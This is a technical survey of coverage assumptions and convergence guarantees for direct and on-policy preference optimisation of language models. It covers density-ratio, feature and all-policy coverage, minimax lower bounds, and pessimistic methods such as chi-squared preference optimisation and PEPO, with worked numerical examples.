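# Coverage assumptions in on-policy preference optimisation and the limits they set on convergence guarantees

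## Preference optimisation, on-policy sampling and what coverage measures

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. It suits tasks where people find it easier to rank two answers than to write a good one. In the on-policy form, the model being trained generates both responses, a person or another model picks the better one, and the updated model generates the next pairs.

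If the model rarely produces the kind of response people would prefer, that response rarely appears in a comparison, so training has little chance to reinforce it. Coverage measures how much probability the model supplying the data gives to the responses a good model would give. Proofs that preference optimisation converges usually assume some level of coverage, and that level can determine whether training needs a thousand comparisons or more than anyone could collect.

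### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The theory treats a language model as a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats a complete response as one action. This simplification is fair because the model's own choice of each token (a word or word fragment) is the only source of randomness within a response. The set of possible responses is then finite but combinatorially large. Training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model already fine-tuned on good answers with supervised learning.

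Most analyses assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a reward r(x, y), a number the learner never sees, and the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these chances, because they depend only on differences in reward. The model also rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

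The aim is a policy with high reward that stays near the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses drawn from π, and β sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where reward estimates are accurate, and it stops the model collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

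This objective has an exact solution. Put the reward and the penalty under one expectation, and J becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)\Big], \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the target. It takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential factor in the reward. The same identity gives an exchange rate that matters later: any policy falls short of the target, in KL-regularised reward, by exactly β times its KL divergence from the target.

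Knowing the formula does not make the target easy to reach, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. Take logarithms in the formula for the target and solve for the reward:

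$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, and the awkward term log Z(x), which is the same for both responses, cancels. The probability of each label now depends only on the target and reference policies. Replace the unknown target with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

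$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum \log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(x,y^+) - \ell_\theta(x,y^-)\big]\Big), \qquad \ell_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Each step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force where the current policy ranks the pair wrongly. If the two responses are identical, the two terms cancel and the pair teaches the model nothing. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task.

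### Where the comparisons come from

The loss does not specify which policy generates the responses. In offline training, a fixed sampling policy generates all of them before training begins. The standard DPO recipe draws both responses to each prompt from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, collects the labels, and fits once. In practice, people often reuse a public dataset generated by another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data.

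On-policy training closes the loop:

1. Draw a prompt, and draw two responses to it independently from the current policy.
2. Ask a labeller which response is better.
3. Refit the policy with the DPO loss, still measured against the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Return to the first step with the new policy.

On-policy methods differ in how much data they collect before refitting and in what they keep. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes Online DPO, which adds one pair per round to a growing dataset and refits on all of it. Despite its name, Online DPO is on-policy, because both responses come from the current policy. Iterative DPO works the same way but with large batches and fewer updates. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that also works in batches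 but fits each new policy to the latest batch alone. Human labels are slow and expensive to gather between updates, so a larger language model often does the labelling.

All of these loops rely on what Xie and colleagues call passive exploration. The policy's own randomness is the only source of variety, and nothing in the algorithm pushes it towards unfamiliar responses. Whether this is enough is the main dispute in this literature, and Xie and colleagues prove that it can fail for an exponentially long time.

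### The linear softmax class

To prove anything about rates, theorists have to say which policies the learner may choose among. Most of the sharper results use the linear softmax class. It starts from a feature map φ that turns each prompt and response into a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. A parameter vector θ then tilts the reference policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big), \qquad \|\theta\|\le R.$$

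The bound R is the log-ratio radius. Since every feature vector has length at most 1, the log-probability of any response under any policy in the class differs from its log-probability under the reference policy by at most 2R.

The analyses then assume realizability, meaning that the target belongs to the class at some parameter θ*. By the formula for the target, this requires the reward to be linear in the features, $r(x,y) = \beta\,\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$ plus a constant for each prompt. For a fixed reward, halving β doubles θ* and therefore the radius the class needs. Worst-case coverage grows exponentially with that radius, so the theory gets hard when β is small.

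For this class, DPO is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, because the expression inside σ simplifies to $\beta\,\theta^\top(\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-))$. The loss is convex, so optimisation is not an obstacle, and the only serious question is whether the data contain enough feature differences in the right directions. A real language model learns its features as it trains, and its loss is not convex in its weights, so results for this class address only the statistical part of the difficulty.

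### Four measures of coverage

Suppose the responses come from a sampling policy μ, which might be the reference policy, the current policy or a mixture. The plainest measure of how well μ serves is density-ratio coverage,

$$C_{\text{ratio}}(\mu) = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

The coverage coefficient equals 1 when the sampling policy matches the target policy and is larger otherwise. A value of 1,000 means that some response appears in the data a thousand times less often than it would if the target policy had generated the data.

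The ratio gets into error bounds through a change of distribution. Suppose you want to estimate the average reward of the target from responses that μ generated, with the rewards known. You can weight each response by $\pi^*/\mu$, and the weighted average is correct in expectation, but a rare response with a huge weight makes it noisy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, work out the price. With one action per episode and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, an estimate within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes on the order of

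$$n \approx \frac{C\,R_{\max}^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where C bounds the weights. Coverage multiplies the whole bill. It also compounds over length, since the ratio for a complete response is the product of the ratios at each token. A target that favours its next token by a mere factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps ends up with a ratio of nearly 14,000.

When μ is the reference policy, the closed-form solution implies that the ratio cannot exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest difference in reward between two responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, this bound is about 22,000, so it still allows very large ratios.

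A learner does not know in advance which policy is the target. It may settle on a bad policy that looks good only because the data say little about the responses it favours. To exclude this, some proofs ask for all-policy coverage, the same ratio taken over every policy in the class Π:

$$C_{\text{all}}(\mu) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

Song and colleagues call this assumption global coverage and describe it as the strongest coverage condition in reinforcement learning. It holds if μ gives every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{all}}$. If the policy class contains every conceivable policy, μ must do this, so $C_{\text{all}}$ must be at least the number of possible responses. That number is extremely large for text, so the assumption is meaningful only for a restricted policy class.

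These ratios predate language-model training and are called concentrability in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning algorithms for large problems fit a value function (an estimate of future reward from each state) by regression, which keeps the average squared error small over the sampled states. Earlier theory needed the error to be small at every state, which regression does not ensure. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, derived bounds in terms of weighted average errors instead. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, extended the technique to infinite state spaces and finite samples. Their bounds scale with the "concentrability of the future-state distributions", which is roughly how much more often a learner might later visit some states than the sampling distribution draws them.

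Early definitions took a weighted sum of worst-case ratios, one for each time step. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the sum with a simpler and tighter comparison between a policy's overall visiting frequencies and the data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proved a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, sample-efficient learning is impossible without some limit on concentrability, even when the data are otherwise benign. Later work found algorithms that need the ratio to be small only for the optimal policy, a condition that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as much weaker than a uniform bound over all policies.

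Both ratios treat every response as unrelated to every other, which is pessimistic. Suppose people's preferences depend only on a response's length and tone. Comparisons among ordinary responses then reveal how much each matters, and the learner can work out the value of a short, warm reply it has never seen. Feature coverage takes account of this. Define the feature covariance of a policy as

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)^\top\Big],$$

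where $\bar\phi_\pi(x)$ is the average feature vector for prompt x. Feature coverage is the smallest factor that lifts the covariance under the sampling policy above the covariance under the target in every direction:

$$C_{\text{feat}}(\mu) = \min\{C : V(\pi^*) \preceq C\cdot V(\mu)\}.$$

The definition suits comparisons because DPO in the linear class learns only from differences between the features of two responses. If the responses are drawn independently from μ, the average squared difference in any direction is exactly twice the covariance in that direction. Kim and colleagues use this measure and note that it never exceeds density-ratio coverage and can be far smaller. They also use a local version to track how it changes as the sampling policy approaches the target.

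Coverability removes the sampling policy from the definition altogether. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it by asking what coverage the best possible data distribution would achieve. For responses to prompts, in the form that Xie and Foster's 2024 paper uses, it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

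Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, writes coverability as the sum over outcomes of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each outcome. For a single prompt, this is $\sum_y \max_{\pi}\pi(y)$, and the best μ samples each response in proportion to its term in the sum. Coverability is therefore at most the number of responses and at most the number of policies in the class.

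Coverability depends on the problem rather than the reference policy, so it can be very small even when a badly chosen reference policy makes all-policy coverage very large. The 2022 paper showed that low coverability is enough for an algorithm with deliberate exploration to learn efficiently online, given a suitable class of value functions, even if the algorithm never identifies the distribution that achieves it. The same paper proved that the corresponding single-policy condition is not enough. This makes sense because that condition always holds, since a distribution that copies the optimal policy always exists and covers that policy perfectly.

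### One prompt, two responses

These numbers can be far apart, as in an example with a single prompt and two possible responses, one good and one bad, whose rewards differ by 1. The reference policy gives the good response probability 0.001, and β is 0.11, close to the default in the DPO experiments.

The target multiplies the odds of the good response by $e^{1/0.11}$, or about 8,900. This raises the odds from about 1:999 to about 9:1, a probability of about 0.9. The reference policy falls short of the target by about 0.25 in KL-regularised reward, a quarter of the reward gap.

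Density-ratio coverage is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or about 900. All-policy coverage is 1,000 if the class includes the policy that always gives the good response. Coverability is at most 2, because a policy that splits its probability evenly between the two responses gives each one half the highest probability any policy could give it. For feature coverage, suppose the single feature is 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one. The covariance is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the good response. This is about 0.091 under the target and 0.001 under the reference policy, a ratio of about 90.

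In this example, feature coverage reflects how often a pair of responses is informative. A pair is informative only if it contains one good and one bad response, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, that is about one pair in 500. There is a 37% chance that 500 pairs include no informative pair, and the labeller picks the bad response in 27% of informative pairs. At p = 0.1, about one pair in six is informative.

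| Probability of the good response when sampling | Density-ratio coverage | Feature coverage | Average number of pairs per informative pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 900 | 90 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 9 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Most of the wait for informative pairs happens at the start. Raising the good response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the average reward by only a tenth of the reward gap between the two responses, but it makes the next comparison almost 90 times as likely to be useful. This is the optimistic case for on-policy sampling, but the same row of the table also supports a pessimistic one. Until an on-policy learner draws an informative pair, it samples only duplicates, which provide no signal for updating the policy.

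In the table's fourth row, an even split yields three times as many informative pairs as the target policy would. The best policy for gathering comparisons therefore differs from the best policy to deploy, even with only two responses.

### Reading a convergence guarantee

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that, under given assumptions (Bradley-Terry labels, realizability, some bound on coverage), the learned policy is within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ after n comparisons. The sample complexity is the n that suffices. Some theorems instead bound regret, which is the shortfall in KL-regularised reward, either for the final policy or summed over rounds.

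"Within ε" can mean different things in different papers. Xie and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, measure the shortfall in KL-regularised reward, while Kim and colleagues mostly measure the distance between the learned parameter vector and θ*. In the linear class, the KL divergence from the target is at most the square of that distance, and the shortfall in reward is β times the KL divergence. Two papers can therefore report different exponents without contradicting each other, because a parameter error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ corresponds to a reward shortfall that shrinks like 1/n.

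The multipliers deserve as much attention as the exponent. Researchers in many fields normally report how n depends on ε and call everything else a constant. Jiang and Xie warn against this in reinforcement learning, where one of those "constants" can be exponentially large. In preference optimisation, that term is most likely to be coverage, which may be exponential in 1/β.

Convergence rates also depend on whether we count rounds or comparisons. The two counts are equal for online DPO, which draws one pair per round, but they differ when each round draws a batch. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of on-policy DPO falls by a constant factor in every round, provided each batch is larger than a threshold that grows with coverage. The error therefore falls exponentially in the number of rounds until it reaches a floor determined by the batch size. With β of order 1/R, and ignoring logarithmic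 and dimension factors, this floor is about $R/\sqrt{n}$ for batches of n comparisons.

Suppose 10,000 comparisons per round meet the threshold and each round halves an initial error of R. After seven rounds and 70,000 comparisons, the error reaches the floor, around R/100, and the theorem guarantees no further reduction from an eighth round of the same size. Halving the error again requires batches of 40,000 comparisons.

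## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Learning from a fixed sampling policy μ is the baseline that on-policy methods have to beat. The learner cannot improve μ's coverage, so responses that μ rarely generates stay rare in the data however long the optimisation runs.

### What a small loss guarantees

Every policy $\hat\pi$ that DPO might return has an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log(\hat\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a constant for each prompt. Minimising the DPO loss fits this reward to the labels. Song and colleagues start from a standard result about such fits. With n comparisons, the squared error in the predicted reward gap between two responses, averaged over pairs from μ, is at most some $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ that shrinks like 1/n.

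The guarantee concerns the average squared error, which can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. Suppose the data come from the reference policy, which gives one response probability $1/m^4$, and the implicit reward is too high by $m$ for that response but correct for all others. The average squared error is then $m^2/m^4 = 1/m^2$, which shrinks as $m$ grows, even though the error on that response increases.

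At m = 10, the response appears once in 10,000 draws and adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. If all responses are equally good and β = 1, the fitted policy multiplies the weight of the rare response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and produces it 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, it produces almost nothing else. A set of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of omitting the response. Held-out comparisons from the same sampling policy would probably miss it too, so a good validation loss is only weak evidence that the error is absent.

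To turn the fitting error into a shortfall in KL-regularised reward, Song and colleagues use the fact that $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for its own implicit reward. Whatever it loses under the true reward must therefore come from differences between the two rewards:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r - \hat r\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[r - \hat r\big].$$

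The first term is large if the learner underrates responses that are likely under the target, and the second adds to the shortfall if the learner overrates responses that it is likely to produce. The fitting guarantee holds under μ, but both averages are taken under other distributions. Rewriting them as averages under μ introduces one density ratio for each response in the pair, and taking a square root then gives a shortfall of order $C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}$.

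All-policy coverage enters through the second term, since the learned policy could be any policy in the class. With $C_{\text{all}} = 1{,}000$, as in the earlier two-response example, keeping the shortfall to 0.1 requires an average squared error of about $10^{-8}$. Because this error shrinks like 1/n, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coverage coefficient.

### A response the reference policy never writes

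That argument shows that all-policy coverage is enough for DPO. Song and colleagues also prove that it is necessary, using a problem with one prompt and three responses, where the reference policy produces only the first two. If a policy's implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}$ for both of these, their probabilities equal the target's multiplied by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}/\beta}$. With $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}} = 0.0001$ and β = 0.1, the factor is about 0.905, and the other 9.5% of the probability has to go to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and its KL-regularised reward is minus infinity.

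More comparisons would not reveal the problem, because both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount. The gap between them is therefore correct, and this policy has the same DPO loss as the target on any dataset the reference policy could generate. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method that uses a squared loss, even when the learner minimises the expected loss exactly.

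This existence result shows that a disastrous policy can fit the data as well as the target does, but gradient descent might never find it. A real language model also gives every response some probability, which makes the loss in KL-regularised reward finite, though it can still be large. If the reference policy gave the third response probability $e^{-100}$, putting the same 9.5% probability on that response would lower the KL-regularised reward by about 0.93, nearly the whole reward range when $R_{\max} = 1$. A particular fifty-token response has roughly that reference probability if each token has a probability of about 13%.

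The linear softmax class prevents an infinite loss by limiting every density ratio to $e^{2R}$. Shared features can also make it possible to infer the relative reward of a response that is missing from the comparisons. In another example from the same paper, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward is linear with weights 10 and 1. The first two responses have rewards 10 and 5.5. Their gap of 4.5 is enough to infer that the third response is worse than the second by another 4.5, even if the third never appears in a comparison.

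### Fresh samples without fresh labels

The older two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also fits its reward model to fixed comparisons, but then trains the policy on new responses that the policy generates during training. Song and colleagues show that this method needs a weaker coverage condition if the reward model's outputs are bounded.

Suppose the fitted rewards span at most $R_{\max}$. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference policy on the fitted, KL-regularised objective, or training would have done better to stay where it started. Its gain in fitted reward is at most $R_{\max}$, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $R_{\max}/\beta$. The proof then needs coverage only for policies within that distance:

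$$C_{\text{KL}} = \max_{\pi:\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\le\, R_{\max}/\beta}\;\;\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The shortfall is of order $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}$. This bound is never worse than the one for DPO, but it may not be much better, because a KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and β = 0.1, the divergence can be at most 10. A policy that gives some response probability 0.1 can stay within this limit even if its ratio for that response is close to $e^{100}$. The exact optimum for a bounded reward cannot have such a ratio, since the closed-form solution limits it to $e^{10}$.

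Part of the advantage over DPO comes from assuming that the reward model is bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would fail on the same three-response problem. They defend the assumption by pointing out that engineers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's outputs during training. DPO has no comparable step, because it never computes the implicit reward of a response outside its dataset.

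The hybrid method HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the labelled comparisons and adds the control that DPO lacks, a penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on divergence from the reference policy. It estimates this penalty from fresh responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no labels, because the estimate only compares each response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference policy, and the learner can compute both.

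DPO already contains β, but β acts only on responses in the dataset. In the three-response problem with the leak, about one fresh sample in ten would be the third response. Because the reference policy almost never writes that response, the next update would make it less likely, whether or not people like it. HyPO can therefore weaken the coverage condition by keeping the policy away from responses the reference policy rarely writes, but it cannot discover which of those responses are good.

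The theorem covers an idealised HyPO that enforces the limit $R_{\max}/\beta$ exactly, and it gives the same $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}$ bound as the two-stage method. In the practical algorithm, λ is a tunable setting because the right limit is unknown. The algorithm also has to generate text during training, which plain DPO does not.

### A limit on every offline method

A better method might get more out of the same comparisons, but Kim and colleagues derive a minimax lower bound that limits the improvement. For any estimator, some target in a given set makes the error at least as large as the bound. Their result concerns how fast the error can fall once a learner has seen a good response, whereas earlier lower bounds, including the one by Xie and colleagues, concern how long the learner may wait to see one.

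The bound uses the local coverage function C(r), the worst feature coverage among sampling policies whose parameters lie within distance r of the target's. The reference policy has parameter zero and the target's parameter lies within distance R of it, so C(R) applies at the start.

The construction has one prompt and d + 1 responses. Each response has its own feature, so learning about one gives no information about the others. The reference policy assigns nearly all its probability to one response and splits the small remainder, $q = d\,e^{1-R}$, equally among the other d. With d = 10 and R = 10, each of the ten rare responses has a probability of about 1 in 8,100.

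The target is nearly uniform, with each response having a probability of about 1/(d + 1). Its parameters are raised by a small amount τ for half of the rare responses and lowered by τ for the other half. The learner may know all of this except which rare responses belong to which half.

No estimator can reliably work that out from too few comparisons, for the following reasons:

1. Only about a fraction 2q of the pairs contain a rare response. The rest pit the common response against itself.
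2. When a rare response does appear, two candidate targets predict almost the same chance of winning. The predictions differ by an amount of order τ, and the evidence from one label is of order τ².
3. All n comparisons together therefore supply evidence of order nqτ².
4. The number of candidate targets grows exponentially with d, even if any two of them must differ on a fixed share of the responses. Telling them apart takes evidence proportional to d.
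5. If τ² is below a constant times d/(nq), any rule for choosing a candidate is wrong at least half the time. This step uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how well anyone can identify a hidden item from limited information.

A wrong choice gets a fixed share of the d parameters wrong by 2τ each, so the total error is of order dτ. In this construction, C(R) is of order d/q, which gives

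$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_1 \;\gtrsim\; d\,\sqrt{\frac{C(R)}{n}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\;\gtrsim\;\min\left\{\frac{C(R)}{n},\,\frac{1}{d^2}\right\}.$$

The symbol ≳ hides a constant, and the subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute errors in all the parameters. The KL error has no square root because, near a uniform target, KL divergence behaves like the squared Euclidean distance divided by d. If each of the d parameters is off by about τ, the divergence is about τ². The cap is 1/d² because the construction never uses a τ above 1/d. This divergence is from the target to the learned policy, the reverse of the one that gives the shortfall in reward, but the two are nearly equal when the policies are close.

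In the example with d = 10 and R = 10, a million comparisons include each rare response only about 250 times. Extra data reduces the error at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, but coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed for any given accuracy. Reaching a parameter error of ε takes at least on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, whereas the number required by Kim and colleagues' guarantee for on-policy DPO does not scale with that full product. HyPO's fresh samples do not remove this lower bound, because unlabelled text from a known policy contains no information about the reward.

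The dependence on dimension changes if the distance uses another norm, such as the Euclidean norm. For any p-norm with p > 1, the lower bound becomes $\sqrt{d\,C(R)/n}$, where C(R) is now of order $e^{2^{1-1/p}R}/d$. The factors of d cancel, so the error no longer grows with dimension.

The reason is that the norm determines which reference policy has the worst coverage. Under the 1-norm, moving one parameter by R reaches the bound. The construction uses nearly all of that movement to make one response common, which leaves d equally rare responses that the learner has to resolve. Under the Euclidean norm, splitting the movement between two parameters makes coverage worse. Raising one response's parameter by $R/\sqrt2$ and lowering another's by $R/\sqrt2$ opens a gap of $\sqrt2\,R$ between them. The worst policy therefore has a single extremely rare response, and only that response's parameter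 is hard to learn. At R = 10, the gap corresponds to a probability ratio of about 1.4 million, against 22,000 for a gap of R.

These are worst cases, in which the reference policy is chosen to be unhelpful and the responses share no features. If the reference policy already produces good answers fairly often, the coverage coefficient is much smaller, and far fewer comparisons are needed to satisfy the bound.

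### Pessimism

The lower bound depends on how well the data cover the target policy, while the guarantee for offline DPO depends on how well they cover every policy. Pessimism closes much of this gap. A pessimistic learner judges each response by the lowest reward reasonably consistent with the data, so it does not favour a response merely because there are too few comparisons to show it is bad.

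This works because, if the estimated reward never exceeds the true one, the second term in the earlier inequality can only reduce the shortfall, so the proof can drop it. The remaining term depends only on how much the learner underestimates rewards on the target's responses, so the data need to cover only the target. Reinforcement learning theorists call this single-policy coverage.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. The learner averages the rewards for each response, subtracts a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, and applies the closed-form solution. With $N_x$ prompts and $N_y$ possible responses, the shortfall is of order $N_xN_yC_{\text{ratio}}/(\beta n)$ when β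 is large and $\sqrt{N_xN_yC_{\text{ratio}}/n}$ when β is small. The paper also proves that no method can improve on either rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses pessimism to reach the 1/n rate when the KL penalty is measured in the opposite direction.

Counting does not work for language models, which seldom write the same long response twice. The KL penalty is a poor substitute because it averages only the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. If a policy gives a response probability 0.1, and that is a million times what the reference policy gives it, the response adds only about 1.4 to the KL divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes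 adding a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio itself, so the same response adds about 100,000. The paper's method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, and its guarantee requires only single-policy coverage for general policy classes.

χPO treats the probability under the reference policy as a measure of how often a response appears in the data, which is correct only if the reference policy generated the data. Public preference datasets often break this assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to people training other models.

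### Pessimism without knowing the data distribution

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove that requirement with a method called PEPO. It measures uncertainty by disagreement among several models:

1. Split the comparisons into L equal parts.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a slightly altered DPO loss. In the version that the theorem covers, the alteration treats a response that won w of N comparisons against another as if it had won w of N + 2. Three wins out of four then count as an even record, while 300 out of 400 barely change.
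3. Put the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale, using responses from the parts that each policy did not train on.
4. For each response, keep the lowest of the L implicit rewards, and apply the closed-form solution to the result.

A response gets a high probability only if all L policies assign it one. The policies give similar estimates where data are plentiful, so taking the minimum has little effect there. Where data are scarce, at least one policy is likely to give a low estimate. If each policy had a one-in-four chance of underestimating a given reward gap, the chance that all of them overestimated it would be $(3/4)^L$. The theorem sets L to about $3.5\log(N_xN_y^2/\delta)$, which is enough to make the combined estimate pessimistic for every prompt and response at once. A larger L would leave each policy with less data for no further benefit.

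The guarantee uses an average form of coverage, $C_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\pi^*(y|x)/\mu(y|x)]$, as well as the usual maximum. The average is more forgiving. A response that the target writes once in 10,000 times, and μ a thousand times less often, raises the maximum to 1,000 but adds only 0.1 to the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$, the shortfall is at most of order

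$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{avg}}\,e^{R_{\max}}N_xN_y^2}{n}},\;\; \frac{C_{\text{ratio}}\,e^{R_{\max}}N_xN_y^2}{\beta n}\right\}.$$

The factor $N_xN_y^2$ is the number of combinations of a prompt and two responses. The theorem assumes the tabular setting, which treats responses as unrelated, so the learner has to estimate each combination separately. For ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, $N_y$ is about $10^{47}$ and its square about $10^{94}$. The bound shows which kind of coverage matters, but it can't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect for a language model.

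The factor $e^{R_{\max}}$ comes from the labels. A response with a reward advantage of 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it takes a great many labels to distinguish an advantage of 10 from one of 12. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that offline methods cannot avoid this exponential factor, which is in addition to any exponential factor in the coverage itself.

They also compare PEPO with χPO and with DPO+SFT, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss. Solving each method's tabular error bound for n, without logarithmic factors, gives these numbers of comparisons for a shortfall of ε:

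| Method | Comparisons that suffice | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | $C_{\text{avg}}\,e^{R_{\max}}N_xN_y^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Nothing about the sampling policy |
| χPO, tuned to the coverage | $C_{\text{avg}}\,e^{4R_{\max}}N_xN_y/\varepsilon^2$ | The sampling policy and $C_{\text{avg}}$ |
| χPO, untuned | $C_{\text{avg}}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}N_xN_y/\varepsilon^2$ | The sampling policy |
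| DPO+SFT | $C_{\text{avg}}^4\,e^{4R_{\max}}N_xN_y/\varepsilon^2$ | A policy that the data cover well |

PEPO requires less knowledge, and its guarantee depends less on coverage and the reward range but has an extra factor of $N_y$. The other two methods also have guarantees beyond the tabular setting, although DPO+SFT's requires a convex policy class. Huang and colleagues prove that it can fail without convexity, and neural networks do not form a convex class. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can handle both general policy classes and an unknown sampling policy.

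PEPO also needs more computation to generate responses. Its output combines L models, and normalising that combination exactly would require a sum over all responses. The exact procedure instead draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it needs more attempts when the models disagree. For their larger experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster token-by-token approximation, which the theorem does not cover. Two or three models were enough to stop the late decline in quality they saw with DPO, whereas the theorem's formula requires 84 for 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and δ = 0.05.

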